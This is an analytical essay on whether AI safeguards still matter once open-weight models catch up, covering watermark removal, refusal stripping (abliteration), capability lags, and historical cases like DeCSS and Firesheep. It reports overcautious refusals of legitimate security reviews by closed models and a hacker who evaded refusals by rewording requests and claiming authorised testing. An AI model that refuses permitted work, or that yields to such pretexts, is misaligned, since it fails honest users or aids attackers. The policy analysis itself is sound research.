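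### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The mark must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art. The Act therefore doesn't require a mark that survives every attack, which would be impossible if Zhang and colleagues' assumptions hold. It exempts some tools, such as those that only help with standard editing.

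Article 50 still applies to providers who release their systems under an open-source licence. But a provider cannot stop people from switching off the mark in copies they run at home, and regulators are unlikely to find out.

The duty applies to small businesses that build on other companies' models. The operator of a small European game that uses Gemini to write its scenes posted *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* on Google's developer forum. The post cites European Commission guidelines that let such a business rely on the model provider's own marking. The operator had found Google's description of text watermarks in the Gemini app, but no definite statement about text from the Gemini API.

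ICTjournal's *Google et OpenAI renforcent le marquage des contenus générés par IA* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI was preparing to add an invisible watermark to ChatGPT's text in the EU. More text from ordinary users should therefore carry a watermark, although a student could still ask a small open-weight model to reword it.

### Watermarks and the six tests

Even with a closed model, enforcement depends partly on the user, who can alter the watermarked file in private. With an open-weight generator, the user also controls whether the file is watermarked at all.

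Different products share SynthID's design, and other schemes have similar weaknesses. Reusing a removal tool takes little skill. UnMarker's code is public, and someone could offer it as a website for people without suitable hardware. Rewording text to remove a watermark takes even less skill, since any chatbot that doesn't watermark its output can do it.

A company can change the mark on future content. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), for example, proposes putting two kinds of mark in the same image to resist UnMarker. A new mark doesn't help with images from which people have already removed the old one, and the detector must still recognise the old mark on billions of others.

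In the cost model, UnMarker's makers have already paid F, and m is up to $2.73 per image. Removing the watermarks from 10,000 pictures would therefore cost up to $27,300, which is an obstacle for someone who wants that many. But an open generator that never adds watermarks avoids both costs, so it defeats the safety measure wherever its pictures are good enough. Removal tools matter mainly to people who need the higher quality of a generator that does add them.

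A watermark that only sometimes survives removal is more useful against a long campaign than against a hoax that needs a single fake picture, because a campaign gives the detector many chances. If SynthID still recognised 21% of cleaned pictures, and each result were independent, someone who posted 20 of them would have less than a 1% chance of getting them all through. A public detector removes much of this protection, because the person can check each picture first and post only the ones it doesn't recognise.

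## Do a lab's safeguards still matter when an open model is nearly as capable?

People can avoid the SynthID watermark by using an image generator that doesn't add it, so they don't have to attack it. Refusals and filters can fail in the same way. If another model gives equally good help, even an unbreakable safeguard prevents no harm, because the people it blocks switch to the other model. Economists call this substitution.

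The harm a safeguard prevents therefore depends on the gap between the guarded model and the next best one. Suppose 100 people want to build attack software. Five would succeed without AI, 25 with the best unguarded open-weight model, and 30 with a leading closed model. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would stop only five of those 30, since the other 25 could switch to the open one. If the open model were weaker and only eight people could succeed with it, the same safeguards would stop 22.

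### The two parts of a head start

Open-weight models keep improving, so safeguards on a closed model buy time at best. This head start has two parts:

head start = time until an open model catches up + time to strip its safeguards

Removing an open model's refusals usually doesn't take long. Altered copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days, and Anthropic spent only about $4,400 to remove the refusals itself.

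For some hacking tasks, open models have no refusals to remove. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 30 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes ten long tasks in which the model had to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program. These tasks stated no malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 never refused. The security firm Irregular also got no refusals when it gave GLM-5.3 13 simulated attacks to carry out, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. For cyberattacks, then, the head start from a lab's safeguards lasts little longer than the time an open model takes to catch up.

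### How far behind are open models?

Testers measure this lag by finding the closed model whose scores an open model matches, then counting the months between their release dates. The measured lag depends on what they test.

| Tester | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag | What the test counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | Success on 70 short hacking tasks |
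| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | Steps completed in a long simulated attack |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Several cyber tests combined |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | Tests in cyber, software, science and mathematics combined |

AISI's short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website, and a model gets five attempts at each. The long attack has 32 steps in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has few such networks and couldn't tell whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of what it was doing during a long task. The networks also had no defenders and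 no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-guarded company.

The four-to-seven-month range applies to the best open model. On the long attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the leaders in hacking even when new.

AISI found a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. The gap appears to have narrowed since then, but the newer figures come from only two open models, and AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change further.

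Open models were also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. The gap was wider between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at $0.28. Someone seeking to misuse a model could run DeepSeek's about 44 times for the price of one run of Opus 4.5. Extra runs make up for a lower success rate, but only on tasks the cheaper model can sometimes do.

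### Why the past lag is a poor forecast

A lag measured in June compares an open model with closed models that are already several months old, so it doesn't show how long the newest closed models will stay ahead. This limitation mattered a great deal in 2026 because Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

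If open models had stayed four to seven months behind that trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. AISI warned that its measured lag could not predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By Anthropic's measure, it had almost caught up with Mythos Preview in less than five months. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from post-training, the training that follows the main run. Its scores on tests of exploit writing more than doubled. Z.ai says the model's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*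 (2026).

A lab's head start over open models is hard to plan around. Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in two months without training a new base model. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another well-funded group could in principle have done similar training without announcing the result.

### Did GLM-5.3 match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic compared the two models by how often they produced a finished exploit. GLM-5.3 did so in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (13.7%), according to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes more than half the time, so the result is not good evidence that Mythos Preview was better at this task. Even if the difference is real, someone misusing GLM-5.3 would need about 8.2 attempts per exploit, compared with 7.3 for Mythos Preview. On this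 measure, Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview did little good once GLM-5.3's weights were public.

CAISI's July figures give a very different impression. On the ExploitBench test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GLM-5.2 only 21.4%. One reason is that CAISI tested the older GLM model. The other is that CAISI's scoring gives partial credit for an unfinished exploit, while Anthropic's count gives none. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, a model can earn up to 16 "capability flags", from making the program crash to taking full control of it, and CAISI reports the share of all flags the model captured.

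Two models can tie on finished exploits and still get very different flag scores. For example, each might take full control through five of the 41 flaws (12.2%), but on the other 36, the first might get two flags per flaw and the second ten. The first would then have captured 152 of the 656 flags (23%) and the second 440 (67%). The second model is clearly better at hacking, and someone who can finish its partial exploits by hand would get much more from it. Someone with no skill might get about the same from either, because an exploit that only crashes the browser doesn't give them control of it.

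Z.ai's own figures also show a gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5 (Baptista and Chen, 2026). In a timed test of attack development, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in the first two hours and Mythos 5 finished 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 finished only 25 more, while Mythos 5 finished 66 more. This suggests that many of the remaining tasks were too hard for GLM-5.3, in which case a misuser could not close the gap just by running it for longer.

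Z.ai also reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks for code that makes the program crash. This result is weaker evidence that the models are equal. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated, because leading models already score close to the highest mark possible given its faulty questions.

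Open models still trail closed ones most clearly in long attacks. Irregular's 13 scenarios require a model to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depend on one another, and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models. Epoch AI lists success rates per run on the same test of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Even if GLM-5.3 had completed its three scenarios on every run, its rate would have been three in 13, or 23%, assuming Irregular used the same scenarios for all the models. The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

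Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding flaws may also be memory. In a separate test, Irregular put new flaws into well-known open-source programs and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which can help it spot what has changed. It couldn't do this with private software it had never seen. Irregular has found the same behavior in closed models, so it inflates their scores too.

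Together, these tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview at writing single exploits but further behind at carrying an attack through a network. Safeguards on the closed model therefore do little to stop someone who needs one exploit, but more to stop someone who wants the model to run the whole attack.

The gap varies just as much outside hacking. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on graduate-level science questions and Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, but on a test of rewriting software in another programming language, the scores were 41.7% and 80.1%. Neither test measures whether a model could help with a biological weapon, and AISI cautions that its cyber results are not evidence about other abilities.

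### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the public. The main worry, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), was the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could secure important software. It also offered up to $100 million worth of use of its models.

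Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Epoch AI used public records to count the serious flaws that 21 large organisations reported. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, said leading models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks.

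It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI points out that companies suddenly spent far more on looking for flaws, and that older models might have found many of them for the same money. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) also notes that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without the model. Its advantage was much clearer in writing exploits, which also helps defenders because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. Defenders might therefore have achieved much of this without a restricted model, but they might not have spent the money without the alarm that Mythos Preview caused.

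Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the software's makers fix it and users install the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the delay in installing fixes the "patch gap". A fix can also help attackers, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw.

These delays can quickly use up a head start. GLM-5.3's weights were due about 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on day 60 and the software's makers release a fix 45 days later, on day 105. A company that installs the fix within 30 days is protected by day 135, just before the weights come out. A company that takes 60 days is not protected until day 165, about 22 days after the weights come out. Both are also at risk from day 105 until they install the fix, because a skilled attacker can study it to find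 the flaw.

Z.ai tried a much shorter head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. The company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Two weeks may be enough to warn a few software makers, but it is hardly enough for them to write fixes and for everyone else to install them. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require lasting registration for their most capable hacking models.

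### Is a few months worth having?

The security writer Tom Uren thinks restricting access to dangerous models has already failed. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), he calls keeping them from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on improving security instead. His main example is a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker, who was not very skilled, told the models he was doing an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. Uren thinks an open model on the hacker's own computer could now do the same job.

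The example supports Uren's claim that ordinary hacking no longer needs a leading model. It is weaker evidence that safeguards on closed models are pointless. The hacker chose closed models, perhaps because they were better or easier to use, and their safeguards barely hindered him. Stronger safeguards might have slowed him down, at least until he learned to use something else. More fundamentally, Uren argues that a request for a real security test looks the same as a criminal's, so a filter can't distinguish them without information about the user. That favours checking users' identities over making filters stricter, but criminals can avoid identity checks too when an open model is capable enough for the task.

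Saxe goes further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that privately run open models are the greater danger. Criminal groups do many kinds of work, and mostly no single task holds them back, so a model that is fairly good at all of them could help more than one that excels only at writing exploits. If Saxe is right, the lag behind the best closed models is the wrong thing to watch, because an open model may become good enough for most crime long before it matches them. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported similar worries among security researchers about how cheap such help had become.

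AISI values open models' lag as "preparation time", when defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Epoch AI concludes that making Mythos's abilities widely available would probably force organisations to fix flaws much faster or suffer many more successful attacks.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Uren wants organisations to improve their security before everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5, and a head start gives them time to do that. Every flaw that users fix in those months stays fixed when open models catch up, so even a short delay can have lasting benefits. But the benefits depend on defenders using the time. Five months helps a software company that is searching its code with Mythos Preview, but not a hospital that hasn't updated its computers in years. New closed models will also find flaws that the last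 ones missed, so defenders have to repeat the work.

### Defenders who switched

Honest users can substitute one model for another too. Axios reported in August that the hosting site Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, because leading US models' safeguards blocked its requests. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng describes a similar experience while checking his team's own open-source program for security flaws. He writes that GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks but then refused to go on, and that the service running Fable 5 tried to switch the work to a weaker model. His team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and another open model, Kimi K3.

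Ng saw no security benefit in these refusals, and in his case there probably was none. A developer can reply that it couldn't tell whose code it was looking at, but that reply gets weaker as open models improve. A filter that turns away a hundred honest testers may also stop one serious attacker if no open model can do the job. Once an open model can do it, the attacker switches just as the testers did, and the filter inconveniences everyone without preventing the attack.

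Whole markets can switch to an open model quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of Anthropic taking Fable 5 offline in June. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that US restrictions like the one behind that shutdown make strong open models more attractive. Customers who move to an open model for ordinary work also give its developer a reason to keep improving it, which could shorten labs' future head starts over open models.

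### Who benefits from these claims

Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3, a cheaper rival to Claude, could lead to rules that hurt GLM-5.3, or could deter businesses from using it. But saying that a free model is nearly as capable as Mythos Preview is a poor way to sell Mythos Preview, so the finding helps Anthropic's case for regulation more than its sales. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

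Z.ai has the opposite interest, since it benefits from being seen as equal to the leaders and useful for defence. The Miami Herald reported that its claims to match Mythos unsettled investors already nervous about the value of American AI companies. Z.ai's admission that GLM-5.3 trails Mythos 5 at writing exploits is more believable because it doesn't serve that interest. Outside tests are the most important evidence. Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute both confirm that GLM-5.3 is a large advance for open models, and CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September. None of this evidence measures how much harm the model has done.

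### Attacks so far

On 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but victims often discover attacks late. Investigators may also never learn which model helped, because a model run on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with a developer. Anthropic and OpenAI can at least search their own records for misuse.

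Attackers seemed to be using open tools even before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Axios reported in August that researchers at the security company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents.

In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep AI's offensive abilities out of malicious hands. But the warning was about AI in general, and the hacker in Uren's example used closed models, so neither shows how much open models have added to the threat.

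According to Xiao and colleagues, a large share of the real-world harm from hacking comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet fixed. Many organisations could therefore make good use of a head start without access to Mythos Preview, by installing fixes that already exist.

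## Can the tool be suppressed or the measure repaired?

A head start over open models ends once a capable model and a way to strip its safeguards are both in circulation. After that, companies and governments can try to stop people from getting the tool, or they can change something so the tool no longer helps. The film studios put a lot of effort into the first approach, with modest results, while websites and DNA suppliers have done better with the second.

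### A ban on tools

The US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) in 1998, a year before the DVD decryption program DeCSS appeared. The Second Circuit (2001), an appeals court that heard one of the DeCSS cases, explained that Congress feared digital copying would overwhelm the usual method of finding and suing each infringer, and wanted to stop piracy before anyone had copied the work.

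Section 1201 of US copyright law, which the DMCA added, treats breaking a protection system separately from "trafficking" in tools that break it. Trafficking includes making, importing, selling or giving away such a tool.

| What the protection does | Breaking it yourself | Supplying a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Controls access to a work, as DVD encryption does | Illegal, with exceptions | Illegal, with fewer exceptions |
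| Allows access but limits copying | Not illegal under section 1201, though the copying may be | Illegal, with fewer exceptions |

Under the legal text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a tool is illegal if it meets any one of three tests: its maker designed it mainly to get around the protection, it has little other commercial use, or its supplier markets it for getting around the protection.

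Congress left one box of the table legal so that people who had lawfully obtained a work could make fair use of it, such as by quoting it in a review, according to the legal guide *§ 3.02 Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. But a right to break a protection system is little use to someone who can't write the software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt certain works from the ban on breaking access controls, but these exemptions don't cover tools either. A teacher might be allowed to decrypt a film, but nobody may sell the teacher a program that does it. Separate exceptions do let people make tools for encryption research, authorised security testing and making programs work together.

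The penalties are aimed mostly at businesses. A court can award either actual damages or $200 to $2,500 for each tool or offer of a tool. Only someone who breaks the law wilfully and for financial gain can be imprisoned, for up to five years on a first offence. Hobbyists who give a tool away can lose a lawsuit but are unlikely to go to prison.

### The DeCSS cases

In November 1999, Eric Corley, who published the hacker magazine *2600*, posted DeCSS on the magazine's website. Hundreds of sites posted it around that time. The studios sent letters demanding that many of them take it down, and some refused. In January 2000, the studios sued Corley and others.

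Judge Lewis Kaplan of the Southern District of New York ruled for the studios that August in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes*. He compared printing pirated books to an outbreak from a poisoned well, which ends when the well is closed, because the copyright owner could trace the copies back to a press and shut it down. He compared DeCSS to a disease that spreads from person to person, where finding the first patient achieves very little, because everyone who received the program could pass on a perfect copy. Kaplan concluded that the law had to control the tool, since it could not realistically catch everyone who used it.

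The comparison also suggests how hard controlling the tool would be. Let r be the number of further copies that each copy leads to on average, and q the share of those that somebody removes before they spread. The number of copies in circulation shrinks only if

r(1 − q) < 1

If each copy leads to 1.5 more, the studios have to catch more than a third of copies before they spread. If each leads to ten, they have to catch more than 90%. A lawsuit can raise the share they catch (q), but it can also annoy people into spreading more copies (r). When Kaplan issued a preliminary order against posting DeCSS, Corley took the program off his site but urged others to post it and linked to their copies.

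The defendants argued that a permanent order would come too late because DeCSS had already spread. Kaplan admitted that this troubled him, but replied that if the argument worked, anyone facing such an order could escape it by getting enough other people to break the law too. He wrote that a court would still stop a defendant from burning a pasture even if a wildfire was already heading for it. This is a good reason to hold Corley responsible for his own conduct, but it doesn't show that the order would make DeCSS harder to find. The final order barred the site from posting the program or knowingly linking to it, and the Second Circuit upheld it in November 2001.

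In California, the DVD Copy Control Association, which licensed the encryption, argued instead that DeCSS revealed its trade secrets, and sued Andrew Bunner and others for publishing them. IP Litigator (2004) reports that the state's supreme court rejected Bunner's free-speech defence in August 2003. The association then dropped its lawsuit and asked the appeals court to end the remaining dispute. Bunner objected, and the court reviewed the evidence itself, according to a law journal's account, *DVD Copy Control Ass'n v. Bunner*. It no longer accepted that the encryption method and keys were secret. LexPlug's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* summarises the 2004 decision's rule that wide publication online may destroy a trade secret, and with it the grounds for a preliminary order against publishing it again.

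A trade-secret claim is therefore weakest against the tools that have spread furthest. A developer whose closed model leaked could have the same problem, since the weights would no longer be a valuable secret once enough people had them. A DMCA claim doesn't require secrecy, but whether one is available depends on the country. Norway had no equivalent of section 1201 when police there raided the home of Jon Lech Johansen, the teenager who released DeCSS, in 2000, and prosecutors charged him under an older law against breaking into other people's data. A court acquitted him in early 2003, and an appeals court upheld the acquittal that December, reasoning that he was entitled to access films he had bought.

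### The letters of 2007

The authority behind AACS, the encryption on HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, had a secret that was harder to contain because its processing key fits on one line of text. A forum member published the key in February 2007, and in April the authority began sending letters to demand its removal from websites and from Google's search results.

On Tuesday 1 May, the news-sharing site Digg received a letter and started deleting posts that contained the key and closing accounts. Users then posted the key faster than staff could delete it, and by evening it filled the front page. Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting the posts. People put the number on T-shirts, sang it, and encoded it in the colours of a flag. A Google search for the key found about 9,400 pages that Tuesday afternoon, nearly 300,000 the next morning, and almost 700,000 by Friday.

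The authority had little to gain from the letters. The published key would not work on the new discs about to be released, and anyone who wanted to open older discs had been able to find it since February. Most of the people who spread it in May probably did so because they objected to a company telling them they could not publish a number, not because they intended to copy a film.

### What the law did achieve

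The DMCA was much more effective against companies that sold copying tools openly. In the early 2000s, the American company 321 Studios sold a program called DVD X Copy in ordinary shops. In February 2004 a federal court ordered it to stop, and the company closed that August. In 2008 the software company RealNetworks released a DVD copier whose copies were designed to play only on a few registered computers. A court stopped that too, and RealNetworks paid $4.5 million to settle.

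People who looked for free tools could always find them, but large companies did not build DVD copying into computers or media players as they had with CD copying. Many versions of Linux still leave DVD decryption out of the standard installation, so users have to find and add it themselves. SlySoft, the Blu-ray copying company in Antigua, stayed in business until 2016.

Suppression thus meant that people who wanted to copy a film had to search for the tool, download it and accept some doubt about whether this was legal. That may well have been worthwhile for the studios, who could make money as long as most customers didn't bother. Suppression would be much less useful against a small, determined group.

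### Could a similar law cover AI tools?

Section 1201 itself is a poor fit for abliteration, the editing technique that stops a model from refusing. It protects measures that control access to copyrighted works or limit copying, and it applies only when someone gets around them without the copyright owner's permission. A model's refusals control what the model will write, not whether someone can access or copy a work. Many developers also release open weights under licences that let anyone modify them, so the person who removes the refusals often has the owner's permission.

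Congress could write a new law modelled on section 1201, but free speech would be an obstacle. Kaplan accepted that computer code expresses ideas, and he upheld the ban on posting DeCSS partly because code also makes machines do things. He called the ruling very narrow. It covered programs that defeat access controls on copyrighted works, where there was no other practical way to prevent infringement. It also required that the government be concerned with what the program did rather than any message in it. A court might accept a similar argument about Heretic, the free program that automates abliteration, but it would also have to consider that researchers and security testers use such tools lawfully.

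A ban would probably work about as well as the DMCA did. The start-up Abliteration, which sells access to an altered GLM-5.3, has customers, a bank account and an address, so a court could shut it down as easily as one shut down 321 Studios. Cloud companies and app stores would stop offering altered models. But people could keep copying Heretic, as they did DeCSS.

### Where Hugging Face draws the line

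For now, the sites that host altered models make most of the decisions about them. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that a month later the same uploader still had other altered models on the site, including another version of GLM-5.3 that lacked refusals, which users could download after accepting some conditions. A different uploader described a GLM-5.3 variant as built for offensive cybersecurity and claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

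Its content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The word "designed" makes the ban depend on the uploader's purpose. Someone who removes a model's refusals may want it to attack computers or only to stop declining harmless questions, and the resulting files could be identical. In practice, the site has to judge purpose mostly from the upload's name and description.

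This resembles the DMCA's third test, which covers tools that their suppliers market for breaking protection. Used alone, a marketing test is easy to pass, because the uploader can rename the model without changing the weights. It has some value, since a model that isn't advertised for attacks is a little harder for an inexperienced attacker to find. But such a test can't be the reason that a variant described as built for offensive cybersecurity stayed up.

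The policy also bans content that attempts to generate malicious code. A strict reading would cover almost any capable programming model, including many that nobody has altered, so the site can hardly apply it that way. The policy sets a stricter standard for some other harms. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes a requirement that uploaders take steps to minimise the risk that people could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. That standard depends on what a model could do, regardless of what its maker intended. Applying it to hacking would cover far more altered models, along with many that security testers use every day.

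GitHub, the largest host of program code, judges AI tools in context, including how their makers configure and market them. It limits access to security tools only in rare cases, such as when attackers are using the site itself to deliver an attack. It then usually puts the content behind a login and tries to make the restriction temporary. When its community flags a model as high-risk, Hugging Face can similarly show it less prominently, ask the owner to make it private, or require users to request access. These options suit altered models better than an outright ban, because researchers keep access and casual visitors don't come across the files.

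A single site has limited power to suppress a tool, because other sites can host copies. For 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a reporter used an archive of Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to find Hugging Face copies of models that had been on Civitai. The archive listed the copies as "mirrors", as *2600* had once listed other sites that carried DeCSS.

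Large models are harder to mirror than the AACS key, which was short enough to print on a T-shirt. Storing and sending GLM-5.3 costs money, so r should be lower and takedowns more useful. But an uploader whose page is taken down still has the altered weights and can post them elsewhere without paying again to remove the refusals. Takedowns achieve even less for small models, because anyone can alter those with Heretic.

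### Laws against removing AI labels

US copyright law already forbids removing one kind of label. Under Section 1202, it is illegal to remove "copyright management information", such as a work's title, author, owner and terms of use, knowing that doing so will help someone infringe copyright. An AI watermark usually isn't copyright management information, and a person who removes one to pass off a fake photograph as real doesn't necessarily infringe anyone's copyright. Section 1202 also doesn't ban tools for removing this information.

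China has come closest to a DMCA for AI labels. Its labelling rules, in force since September 2025, forbid maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels on AI-generated content, or supplying others with tools or services for doing so. In the United States, senators proposed the COPIED Act in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would ban tampering with information about where content came from as part of an unfair or deceptive business practice.

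California has concentrated on companies. Its AI Transparency Act makes large AI providers put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate. If a provider learns that a business customer has disabled the disclosures, it must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours. Under amendments signed in October 2025, from January 2027 large platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from what users post, and sites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly offer generators that don't add the disclosures.

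The duty on download sites is the most interesting of these because it deals with unmarked generators rather than removal tools. It should make such generators harder to come across, but like the EU's duty to mark, it can't control the copies people run at home.

Laws against removal tools can also stop people from finding out that a watermark is weak. In 2000, a music industry group invited the public to try to remove its experimental audio watermarks, and a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten succeeded. When the researchers planned to present their work the following spring, the industry warned that they might be breaking the DMCA. They withdrew the paper, then presented it that August after going to court. The researchers who made UnMarker, the free tool for removing image watermarks, similarly attacked seven AI watermarks. China's rules and the US bill reduce the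 danger to such research somewhat by requiring malice or deception. That requirement also makes it hard to act against a tool published as research, even if other people use it to deceive.

### Firesheep

On 24 October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a free Firefox add-on that exploited a weakness security experts had known about for years. When someone logged in to a site such as Facebook, the site encrypted the password, then sent the browser a cookie, a short piece of text that identified the user from then on. Most sites didn't encrypt anything after the login. On an open Wi-Fi network, like those in many cafés, anyone nearby could therefore copy the cookie and use the account, an attack called session hijacking.

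Earlier programs could do this, but they took some skill. Firesheep listed nearby people's accounts in a sidebar, with names and photographs, and a double click opened one. People downloaded it more than 100,000 times in about a day. Butler said he wanted to make websites protect their users.

Sites could fix the problem by encrypting the whole visit with HTTPS, the standard they already used for logins. Many had avoided this because they thought it would be slow and expensive. Google had shown otherwise in January 2010, when it turned on full encryption for all Gmail users. Its engineers reported that encryption used less than 1% of the servers' processing power and required no additional machines.

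Facebook offered full encryption as an option in January 2011 and finished making it the default in mid-2013. Twitter added the option in March 2011 and made it the default within about a year. Firesheep was one reason for these changes, though Facebook was also responding to the theft of Tunisian users' passwords during the uprising there. Firesheep made delay embarrassing because any journalist could now sit in a café and demonstrate a problem that specialists had complained about.

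Once a site encrypted everything, every copy of Firesheep stopped working against it. Nobody had to find the copies or persuade anyone to delete them. But Firesheep's release left users of slower sites at greater risk for months or years, and publishing a similar tool would be hard to defend if the weakness it exploited could kill people.

### Screening orders for DNA

Wittmann and colleagues took a more careful approach in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for the genetic instructions for a dangerous protein, largely by looking for similarity to known threats. Open AI protein design tools, which scientists use to develop medicines, can produce a version of a protein that looks quite different but might still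 work the same way.

The researchers, led by a team at Microsoft, used such tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. They did this on computers and made none of the proteins. The programs recognised the original proteins well but were unreliable on the altered ones, and at least one missed most of them.

The team confidentially alerted the screening companies and government officials, and worked with them to update the screening programs before publishing. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the altered versions that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The researchers also kept the most sensitive data out of the paper and arranged for a biosecurity organisation to decide who could see that data.

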